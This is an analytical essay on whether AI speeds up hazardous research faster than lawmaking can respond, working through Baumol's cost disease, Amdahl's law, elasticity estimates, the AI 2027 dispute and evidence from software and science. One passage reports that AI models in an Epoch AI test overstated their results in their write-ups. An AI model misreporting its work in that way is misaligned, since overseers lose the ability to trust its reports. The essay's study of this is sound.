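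The cost of lawmaking relative to research could still rise, though for a somewhat different reason than in the 1967 model. In that model, both sectors pay the same wage, so the wage cancels out of their relative cost. If AI does the research, relative cost depends instead on the pay of the people who make laws and the price of the computing that does a researcher's work. Lawmaking becomes relatively more expensive as long as the price of that computing falls faster than their pay, which seems likely if AI is what makes research cheap. Whether wages rise or fall in such an economy depends on how much work still needs people.

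Baumol's reassurance that rising costs stay affordable is weaker here. The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease* points out that it tacitly assumes wages rise because overall productivity does. If AI raises output but not wages, society would still be richer and could still pay for its legislature, but the gains would go to the owners of AI systems and computing hardware. A government that relied on taxing wages would have to find a way to tax those gains before it could spend them on deliberation.

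### Shares of cost, labour and calendar time

If the same number of people worked on research as on lawmaking, at the same pay, lawmaking's share of the total cost in the running example would rise from 33 to 83 per cent. These match its shares of calendar time when the two stages run in sequence, but only because the staffing is equal. The table instead assumes that 20 people work on the law for five years, as before, and that research starts with 100 people. Everyone earns the same, and the third row leaves out the price of the AI.

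| How the research is done | Lawmaking's share of calendar time | Share of labour | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people for ten years | 33% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 people for one year | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 people, each ten times as productive with AI, for one year | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 people for one year, plus computing that costs as much as 190 person-years | 83% | 91% | 33% |

If the work divides perfectly, hiring ten times as many researchers saves nine years but no money. Baumol's model does not cover that case, because output per worker has not changed. The same holds if a laboratory runs ten times as many AI systems at once and pays the full price for each. When AI makes each researcher ten times as productive, lawmaking's shares of labour and cost rise together, as in the 1967 model. If computing instead replaces most of the researchers, lawmaking accounts for nearly all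 the human labour but only a third of the cost.

In the case with 1,000 researchers, lawmaking takes up 9 per cent of the spending but 83 per cent of the time, so a finance ministry looking only at spending could easily miss how much time it takes.

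## How easily fast work can replace slow work

Both models would matter much less if cheap research could replace expensive lawmaking. A country that could produce a vaccine against any new pathogen within a week would depend less on laws that stop people from making new pathogens. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another.

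Suppose lawmaking becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to research. If people respond by using σ per cent less of it relative to research, then σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. σ is close to zero for nuts and bolts, because nobody can make do with fewer nuts by buying more bolts, and very high for two brands of petrol.

Baumol's two cases of demand correspond to two values of σ, which is 0 if people keep consuming the fast and slow products in the same proportions and 1 if they divide their spending between them in constant shares. Slow work takes a growing share of spending only when σ is below 1. In Nordhaus's figures for American industry, relative output fell about three-quarters of a point for each point that relative prices rose, which implies a σ of roughly 0.75 between the products of different industries.

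### One function for both models

Economists often build σ into a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. In words, total output is an average of the amounts of each task that people and machines do, and σ sets the kind of average. When σ is high, a very large amount of one task pulls up the total. When σ is low, the total stays close to the amount of the scarcest task. For two tasks,

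*Y* = (*a*₁*Y*₁^θ + *a*₂*Y*₂^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of the two tasks, and the weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ add up to one. If σ is below 1, θ is negative, so *Y*₁^θ shrinks to zero as *Y*₁ grows without limit, and the amount of the other task still limits total output.

A task that limits the total in this way is a *weak link*. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in record cold and leaked, and the shuttle's other parts could not make up for the failure, however good they were. The economist Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the accident, built a theory of economic development around weak links. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019)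 combines the idea with Baumol's cost disease. It suggests that growth may be limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve, however good people become at everything else.

Now let *x* be the share of output's value that comes from the fast tasks, and let those tasks produce *s* times as much while the amount of slow work stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

((1 − *x*) + *xs*^θ)^(1/θ)

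At σ = 1/2, θ is −1 and the expression becomes 1/((1 − *x*) + *x*/*s*), which is Amdahl's formula with *x* in place of *p*. The table applies it to the running example, with research's share at two-thirds and the amount of lawmaking unchanged.

| σ | Kind of average | Total with 10 times the research | Total with unlimited research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | smallest amount | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | | 1.6 | 1.6 |
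| 0.5 | harmonic | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | | 3.8 | 27 |
| 1 | geometric | 4.6 | no limit |
| infinite | ordinary | 7 | no limit |

The 7 in the last row is also Gustafson's scaled speedup for the same shares. His formula adds up all the work done, measured in years at the old pace, so it counts an extra year of research as equal to an extra year of lawmaking. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants a more detailed simulation, but strange if the extra research produces hazards that the lawmaking is supposed to contain.

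If the fast work speeds up tenfold, the overall speedup differs by a factor of about three between σ = 0.3 and σ = 1. If the fast work speeds up without limit, σ determines whether the overall speedup has a limit.

### Infinitely good at a third of the work

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out the unlimited case for a whole economy. When machines become infinitely productive at tasks worth a share *x* of output, total output is multiplied by

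(1/(1 − *x*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1, which leaves the Amdahl ceiling.

Their first example is software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent at σ = 1/2, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. They then consider AI that does every task a remote worker could do at a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of national income, and they assign half of that to such cognitive work, so *x* is 1/3. Infinite productivity in this work would raise output by about 18 per cent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 per cent at σ = 1/2. At σ = 3/4, output would more than triple.

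A later article by Charles Jones, summarised by Conversable Economist, estimates a gain of 19 per cent if AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula produces that figure if σ is 0.2. The newer estimate therefore has AI taking over more of the economy but treats the remaining work as harder to replace, and these two changes almost cancel out.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) gets a much larger number from what looks like the same assumption. (Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones are different economists, though they wrote the 2019 chapter together.) In his model, a laboratory, company or research agency divides a fixed budget among research tasks to make the fastest progress it can. About a third of research spending goes on machines, materials, buildings and other non-labour inputs. He sets θ at −1, which makes progress a weighted harmonic mean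 of the work done on each task. He notes that Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts in the same way.

If everything in that third of the budget became infinitely productive, research would progress 2.25 times as fast, compared with a maximum of 1.5 times under Amdahl's law.

The results differ because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of work on all the other tasks fixed, while Benjamin Jones's model lets the laboratory move money between tasks. In his model, tasks at which machines are infinitely good cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on the slow tasks. These then receive 1.5 times as much money as before, which raises the gain from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In general, moving the money multiplies the gain by a further 1/(1 − *x*), so the exponent in the formula changes from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ).

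The same adjustment would change Jones and Tonetti's result. If all the people and machines released from cognitive work were equally useful in the remaining tasks, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 78 per cent instead of 18. Many would be less useful, since an accountant, for example, would make a poor electrician, so the true figure for their case is presumably somewhere in between.

Benjamin Jones also considers a more modest case, in which AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, because it can't replace a telescope or a centrifuge. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.44.

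### The same equation with workers and with hours

Once the formula includes movement between tasks, Baumol's model and Amdahl's law are the same equation. In Baumol's case of fixed proportions, σ is 0, and workers move freely to the slow sector as the fast one needs fewer of them. The exponent 1/(1 − σ) is then 1, and the limit is the Amdahl ceiling.

The two models also match before they reach the limit. Let *p* be the share of workers who start in the fast sector and *s* the factor by which their productivity rises. Output per worker is multiplied by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which is Amdahl's formula. Workers in Baumol's economy move to the slow sector as the fast one needs fewer of them, much as a computer moves on to the sequential steps as soon as it finishes the parallel ones. Baumol's formula for slowing growth, *r*/(1 + *Ke*^*rt*), is the growth rate of Amdahl's speedup when *s*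 grows at the rate *r*. If workers start evenly divided and fast-sector productivity rises tenfold, output per worker rises 1.82-fold, already close to its ceiling of 2.

So the Amdahl ceiling can arise in two ways. Either the tasks are strict complements and effort moves freely between them, or σ is 1/2 and effort stays where it is. The running example in strict sequence is the first case, because the job needs both the research and the rules, and effort moves to lawmaking when the research is done.

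### Moving money and moving time

People could beat the ceiling only by using what they saved on the fast stage to speed up the slow one. Suppose that in the running example a single budget pays for both teams, with two-thirds going to the researchers and one-third to the lawmakers. If AI made research free, the lawmakers could have three times as much money. If they then worked three times as fast, their stage would take 20 months instead of five years, and the overall speedup would be 9 instead of 3. Benjamin Jones's formula also gives 9 for a share of two-thirds.

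That calculation holds only if somebody has the authority to move the money, the work can be divided among more people without taking longer to coordinate, and the slow stage consists of work rather than waiting. The two months of safety monitoring in the Covid-19 vaccine trials were waiting. The nine calendar years that AI saves in research also can't be transferred to the legislature. They only let lawmaking start earlier, which Amdahl's formula already counts.

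Time is easiest to move between tasks when the same person does both. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that forecasts of automation should consider how it reallocates workers' time around bottlenecks, instead of averaging the risk to each task. For example, a committee adviser might spend six hours of a ten-hour day reading submissions and four talking to the people a bill would affect. If AI does the reading, the adviser can talk to people for all ten hours, two and a half times as long as before. The law will arrive sooner only if those conversations were delaying it, rather than, for instance, the committee's schedule of meeting every second Tuesday.

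### Estimates of σ

Jones and Tonetti chose σ = 0.3 partly from studies of how easily businesses replace labour with capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. One survey of these studies supports an average of 0.3, while more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 or 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper bounds, because businesses can also respond to higher wages by automating new tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it is within a fixed set of tasks. Even so, an upper bound of 0.7 leaves room for much larger gains than 18 per cent, since unlimited cognitive work would raise output about 2.6-fold at σ = 0.7.

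Their other evidence is the income that businesses earn from computers. Chips have roughly 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown enormously. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected if σ is below 1.

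For research, the estimates come from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately. It found θ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field, which corresponds to σ = 1/2. But the study compared teams made up of different people, and a machine may replace a missing colleague more or less easily than another person would. Jones supports the estimate with an informal test. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

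Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, think much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts is about this one parameter. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do from anywhere, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching because someone has to be there. If the two are complements, the benefit of more intelligence levels off. For example, better teaching materials help only up to a point, because a teacher still has to deliver them in the classroom. If the two are substitutes, output can keep rising as AI grows. Economists tend to assume they are complements, while AI experts who expect explosive growth have to assume they are something like substitutes.

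All these estimates concern goods, services or research. Nobody has measured σ between research and lawmaking, and it probably varies widely by hazard. Research can replace much of what a rule would do where a vaccine or an air filter works well, but σ may be close to zero for hazards with no technical defence.

### Removing the weak links

When σ is low, automating more tasks is more valuable than improving at tasks that machines already do. Benjamin Jones calculates what happens if AI becomes infinitely good at everything machines do in research and also takes over some of the human tasks. Taking over a quarter of them would speed up progress at most fourfold, and taking over nine-tenths at most 225-fold. The tenfold speedup in the running example requires AI to take over slightly more than half. These are gains in progress per dollar in a single field. He adds that progress in the whole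 economy would be a further average across fields, in which the slow ones count most, so tenfold progress in a few fields would fall well short of a tenfold gain overall.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in the past. They estimate that at least 87 per cent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but businesses had never used them for any new task.

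Jones and Tonetti consider a future economy in which 5 per cent of tasks are never automated. These might include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. The last is perhaps the closest to bargaining over a law. Infinite productivity in the other 95 per cent of tasks multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3 and 20 at σ = 1/2. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 per cent, which they describe as succumbing to Baumol's cost disease.

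They also simulate how quickly automation might remove the weak links. In both simulations, automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, so growth speeds up. In the slower one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the rate they estimate for American private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been with steady growth of 2 per cent. Whether the last few tasks can be automated makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

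In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year relative to people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes an economy at that point, but the decades before it are informative. Even with every machine improving at the pace of computers, the weak links delay the explosion for more than 30 years.

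These results depend on an estimate of how fast automation has spread, because nobody keeps statistics on it. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far each was automated in successive decades. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation spread half as fast as estimated, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 for private business. That would remove most of the support for the figure used in the slower simulation.

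### The critics on speed

The blogger Bayesian Investor objects that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger argues that the rate of automation is then the important number, and that AI that learns across many tasks broke the old trend too recently to show up in data ending between 2017 and 2023. The blogger expects robots able to do general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. In an updated run of the faster simulation from Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), presented in May, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

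The objection about data is fair, since a forecast fitted to the years before capable AI agents can't reflect what they changed. The objection about σ goes too far. The blogger expects energy to be one of the remaining limits after 2030, and how much an energy shortage holds back output depends on how easily other things can replace energy, which σ measures. The blogger and Jones and Tonetti disagree less about full automation than it seems, because Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once people are no longer needed for any task. They mainly disagree about whether that takes five years or several decades.

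Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's structure. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it assumes that AI would not change how ideas are generated. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", whose number could grow much faster than the human population. Each change would probably speed up growth, but Coey has not built an alternative model and concedes the economists' maxim that "it takes a model to beat a model".

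Aiming research at bottlenecks is the most relevant of these points for lawmaking, but it helps only where research can improve whatever causes the bottleneck. A company that spends heavily on robotics may develop a robot that can replace an electrician, but better drafting software doesn't remove a legislature's need to find a majority.

### Scarce work and the labour share

Charles Jones argued in a talk that if weak links hold back output, the people who do the weak-link work should be well paid. He gives the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do many things besides reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does the whole job. He also warned in the talk that harms may arrive sooner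 than the benefits.

The share of American income that goes to workers, called the labour share, has fallen notably over the past 40 years, especially in manufacturing and retail, according to Restrepo's survey of research on automation. This seems at first to contradict the argument, because one might expect the labour share to rise if human work is the scarce input.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, though, better machines raise labour's share of income when σ is below 1, just as the falling price of computing cut the share that goes to computers. Automating more tasks lowers labour's share, because income from those tasks then goes to machines instead of workers. A falling share therefore means that the spread of automation has outweighed the improvement in machines, and it doesn't show that σ is above 1. Pay can also rise while its share of a growing total falls, and some workers can gain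 while labour as a whole loses.

The decline also began long before current AI. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use for private business, capital's share rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent by 2023. A trend this old can't by itself show how much AI has added.

Changes in labour's share over the next few decades would be more informative. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing models of growth under advanced AI, find that making capital a better substitute for labour typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel have argued in an essay that the share will fall to zero. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes their essay. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the share falls to zero if machines eventually take over every task. If a few tasks always need people, it rises to 100 per cent, because everything else becomes almost free.

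## How far AI speeds up the research that creates hazards

The running example assumes that AI speeds up all ten years of hazardous research tenfold. This is the simplest form of the argument's first premise, and it is probably too strong, because research has slow stages of its own. By Amdahl's law, even an AI that did its share of the work instantly would make research ten times faster only if that share had originally taken nine-tenths of the time.

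### Proofs and patients

Mathematics has few slow stages. A program can check a formal proof, one that spells out every logical step, soon after an AI has written it. If a step fails, the AI can correct it without waiting for anything outside the computer.

Drug development is very different. Before a regulator approves a drug, doctors have to give it to patients and wait, often for years, to see how their health changes. Faster reasoning can do little to shorten that wait.

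Much of biology lies between the two. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes the experience of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. In 2024, before the team had published its result, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind AI agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's.

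Google DeepMind points out that having the right idea at the start would have saved the team years. It would not have saved the whole decade, because the team spent much of that time proving the idea, and a laboratory with five ranked guesses still has to find out which is correct. The company that makes the tool chose this example, so the example doesn't show how often the first guess is right.

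Benjamin Jones took a similar view of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He called it a huge achievement that will help people design drugs, but he doesn't expect it to speed up cancer drug discovery tenfold, because many of the steps after knowing a protein's shape are experiments.

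### From lines of code to released software

Software development needs no patients or cell cultures, and AI has advanced further there than in most other work. Economists have also measured the bottlenecks better there than anywhere else.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately. The tools belonged to three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

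| What a developer produces | Amount relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at each stage toward finished software. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. Under Amdahl's formula, a 17.3-fold speedup in writing code would produce a 1.3-fold speedup in releases if writing code had been about a quarter of the work. The comparison is rough because AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same job.

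They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but judging by ratings and downloads, people did not spend more time on new apps in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or users need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

A study of a single company shows how people can get round a bottleneck. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Based on comparisons between developers and their colleagues in the same month, the paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The researchers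 are more confident that AI increased the number of pull requests than they are in the exact figure, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The firm's number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. If the firm had kept its old standard of review, this stage might have held up the work from earlier stages. Instead, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes than before.

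The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, which is reassuring, though this measure would miss damage that takes longer to appear. The firm could loosen review, its slow stage, because it set its own rules, whereas a vaccine company cannot decide to skip half of a trial.

### Where scientists' saved time goes

For science in general, most of the evidence is scientists' reports about their own work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain with 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The surveyed researchers said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is a speedup of about 1.2.

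They mostly spent the saved time on more research, as Gustafson would have predicted. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. One would expect the backlog to grow if AI speeds up producing ideas more than testing them. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), *Scientific American*'s account of the study, likewise reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory.

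Scientists' use of ChatGPT fits this pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Still, when OpenAI asked 250 scientists to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, 97.6 per cent expected AI to bring it sooner. *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that this result measures expectations, not how much AI has sped anything up.

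AI could also help choose which candidates in the backlog to test. DeBardeleben argues that if reasoning becomes plentiful, scientists will have to decide which of many candidates are worth taking to the laboratory, weighing how plausible each is, what it would cost to test and how much a result would reduce their uncertainty. An AI that chose well would reduce the number of experiments needed, which would shorten the laboratory stage even though the AI could not speed up the experiments themselves.

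### The dispute over AI 2027

A central question in a dispute about AI research has been whether better choices can make up for slow experiments. AI research also matters for other hazards, because AI that speeds it up could keep raising the speedup factor in every other field.

The dispute concerns *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that describes a series of milestones on the way to superintelligence. For each milestone, *AI 2027* estimates how long people would need to reach the next one without help from AI or additional computing power, and how much AI at that level would speed up the work. The last column below divides the time by the speedup, which treats the speedup as constant between milestones.

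| Milestone reached | Years to the next one without AI | Speedup | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 3.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 | 250 | 0.4 |

More than a century of work thus takes about two years. At superintelligence itself, the forecast puts the speedup at 2,000.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) objected that such speedups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of AI research, including collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs. Newman imagined 200 activities, of which AI excels at 150, is moderately superhuman at 40 and hardly helps with ten. If those ten make up 1 per cent of the work, progress can be at most 100 times faster. A 2,000-fold speedup is possible only if AI leaves no more than 0.05 per cent of the work untouched.

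Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the milestones already take this into account. A system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it matches the best humans at whatever skill would otherwise hold it back. It would also work about 30 times faster than a person, so even if it were only as good as a human at Newman's ten activities, the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000.

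Newman accepted that his argument had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He withdrew the claim that slow activities would limit progress once AI had reached each one, though he still found the largest speedups hard to believe and acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong. But if AI must master all the slow activities before it counts as a superhuman researcher, they delay the milestone instead of the work that follows it. Newman concluded that the early milestones might take longer to reach than he had thought.

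The forecasters had also replied that AI could speed up research by choosing better experiments. If researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments and AI can't speed this up at all, Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to a factor of 2. But if AI chooses much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and progress could more than double. Newman answered that AI research isn't simply the product of two factors, so good choices can't make up for every slow activity. He also thought that AI would learn to choose experiments well only after it had learned to carry them out.

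Both points have some merit. Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed job, and a researcher who needs half as many experiments has a smaller job. How far AI can shrink the job depends on its research skill, which Owen and Bye (2026) measured fairly directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* for the research group Epoch AI. They asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the better of the two reached only 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

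The test covered only one invention, and newer models that already knew of the method did better without fully matching it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. The test shows that models' skill at choosing experiments lagged behind their other skills in 2026, much as Newman expected, but it gives little evidence of how long the lag will last.

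### The slow company

Greenblatt conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back AI research. He argued that the speedup would be large anyway by asking how much a company would suffer if its researchers were *worse*.

A thought experiment compares three AI companies. The first has an ordinary total amount of computing power but only a fifth of the usual staff, none of them better than the median researcher, and a fiftieth of the usual time to think and write code. Greenblatt guesses that the second, an ordinary company, would match its progress in a tenth of the time or less. The third has 50 times as many researchers as the ordinary company, all of them AI systems as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. Its advantages over the ordinary company are roughly like the ordinary company's advantages over the first, so anyone who expects the first to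 progress much more slowly than the ordinary company should expect the third to progress much faster. Greenblatt's best guess is that it would progress about 20 times as fast.

Critics questioned the symmetry, arguing that today's research methods have developed to suit today's balance between researchers and computers. A company that had always had slow staff would have found other methods, such as automating more routine searches, and would suffer less than one that suddenly lost its good researchers. Greenblatt answers that AI companies have already coped with a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012, so there is no reason to think the present balance is special.

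Another critic doubted that extra researchers would add much, since a thousand groups working in parallel might discover the same 20 things 50 times. Greenblatt replied that, even after a large discount for duplication, having 50 times as many researchers would speed up research about fivefold, in addition to the gain from each researcher's own speed. The thought experiment helps expose inconsistent intuitions, but all its numbers are guesses.

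*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces some of the guesses with data. It models AI research as many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Research speeds up as greater capability lets AI take over more of the tasks, and as greater efficiency lets the same computers do more work on the tasks AI already does. If capability lags, the remaining human tasks slow the research as a whole, as in Baumol's model. If efficiency lags, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same computers more thinly across them.

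For AI research to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both AI's efficiency and the limit set on research by tasks only humans can do. Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of effort shrinks the share of those tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit about elevenfold. But it makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the required doubling. The acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of his simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of sustained acceleration, because the simulations only span the range of published estimates. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which Greenblatt thought might be the most important bottleneck.

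### Three years in the laboratory

Greenblatt's argument is clearest for pure mathematics. He expects that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, thinking a thousand times faster, would speed up the field more than a thousandfold. In biology, faster thinking would not shorten the time it takes cells to grow.

Suppose, then, that 30 per cent of the ten years of research in the running example is laboratory time that nobody can shorten. If AI speeds up the other seven years tenfold, to 0.7 years, the hazard becomes usable after 3.7 years instead of one. Research as a whole is then 2.7 times faster, and it can't become more than 3.3 times faster however much AI speeds up the rest. If lawmaking still follows research, the two together take 8.7 years instead of six.

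The 30 per cent is an assumption, so the table shows when the hazard becomes usable with other shares.

| Share of research that is fixed laboratory time | Years with *s* = 10 | Years with *s* = 100 | Years with no limit on *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 3.07 | 3 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.05 | 5 |

If AI makes the rest of the research ten times faster, each additional 10 percentage points in the share of research time spent in the laboratory delays the hazard by 0.9 years. If that share is 30 per cent, making the rest another ten times faster brings the hazard forward by less than eight months. Whether AI research can keep accelerating therefore matters much less for this hazard than whether AI can reduce laboratory time.

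AI might shorten the laboratory time by helping researchers choose better experiments. If this halved the time, the hazard would be usable after 2.2 years. A laboratory could also run experiments in parallel, but only when one doesn't depend on the result of another. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlogs were growing, which suggests that AI has so far added experiments to the queue faster than it has helped complete them.

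### Hazards that skip the trials

The examples from medicine may make hazardous research look slower than it is, because the slowest stages in medicine test whether a product is safe and works. The Moderna vaccine, for example, spent most of its development in human trials and review. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic doesn't need safety trials or regulatory approval.

Suppose that the same ten years of research could lead to either a dangerous pathogen or a medicine, and that the medicine then needs 8.3 years of clinical development, the median that OpenAI reports. Without AI, the pathogen would be usable after ten years and the medicine after 18.3. If AI makes the research ten times faster, except for three years of laboratory work that it can't shorten, the pathogen takes 3.7 years and the medicine 12. That is 2.7 times faster for the pathogen but only 1.5 times faster for the medicine.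 The wait between them is still 8.3 years, but it begins after 3.7 years instead of ten, so people have much less time to prepare for it. Emergency trials could shorten the wait, as they did for Covid-19, and some defenses, such as air filters, don't need clinical trials.

People who make hazards may also skip checks within the research itself. The software firm that He and colleagues studied cut some of its human review to keep up with AI, and someone indifferent to safety could cut far more. If half of the three laboratory years were spent repeating experiments to confirm results, a reckless group might skip the repeats and finish in 2.2 years. For harmful software, which can need almost no laboratory time, the original figure of one year may be more accurate.

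But hazards have weak links too. A pathogen has to survive, infect people and spread, and doing two of these well can't make up for failing at the third. Jones points out that an AI can score 98 per cent in an exam and still be useless for building a rocket, because the other 2 per cent may be what makes the rocket fail. He adds that AI's mistakes are especially hard to notice outside one's own expertise. A group without trained biologists would have the most to gain from AI's advice but would be the least able to tell when it was wrong, so the group might need more experiments than an expert laboratory. Secrecy would slow the group further, since it couldn't openly hire specialists or ask colleagues why an experiment had failed.

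A hazard can also come from researchers who mean no harm. A team developing a vaccine might find a method that others could misuse, and the danger would begin when the method became known, years before the vaccine finished its trials. Such a team has expertise and equipment that a secret group lacks, but it also has to wait for approvals and funding, which a secret group would not. Those months are part of the slow part of the research, along with the time its cells take to grow.

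## Whether lawmaking has to stay at human speed

AI could shorten parts of lawmaking, which the argument's second premise treats as a single block of five years that AI cannot shorten. An AI could read in an hour the ten thousand letters that an official now reads, but it could not shorten the wait for a parliament that does not sit until September. How much time AI can save therefore depends on how much of the five years is analysis.

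Governments sometimes bypass ordinary legislation with emergency powers, expert agencies or private standards, but the five years in the running example refer to ordinary legislation. Some of the evidence below comes from agencies, because they go through most of the same steps and keep better records of how long each takes.

### What sets the length of each step

The table divides lawmaking into eight steps. The division is rough, since most steps have more than one cause of delay.

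| Step | What mainly sets its length | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Cognitive work, then disagreement about whether the danger is real | Searching research for warning signs |
| Gathering evidence | Cognitive work | Most of it |
| Drafting | Cognitive work | Most of it |
| Consulting | Time people need to understand a proposal and reply, then cognitive work | Sorting the replies |
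| Bargaining | Disagreement | Perhaps the search for compromises |
| Fixed waiting periods | Calendar | Nothing |
| Voting | Calendar | Nothing |
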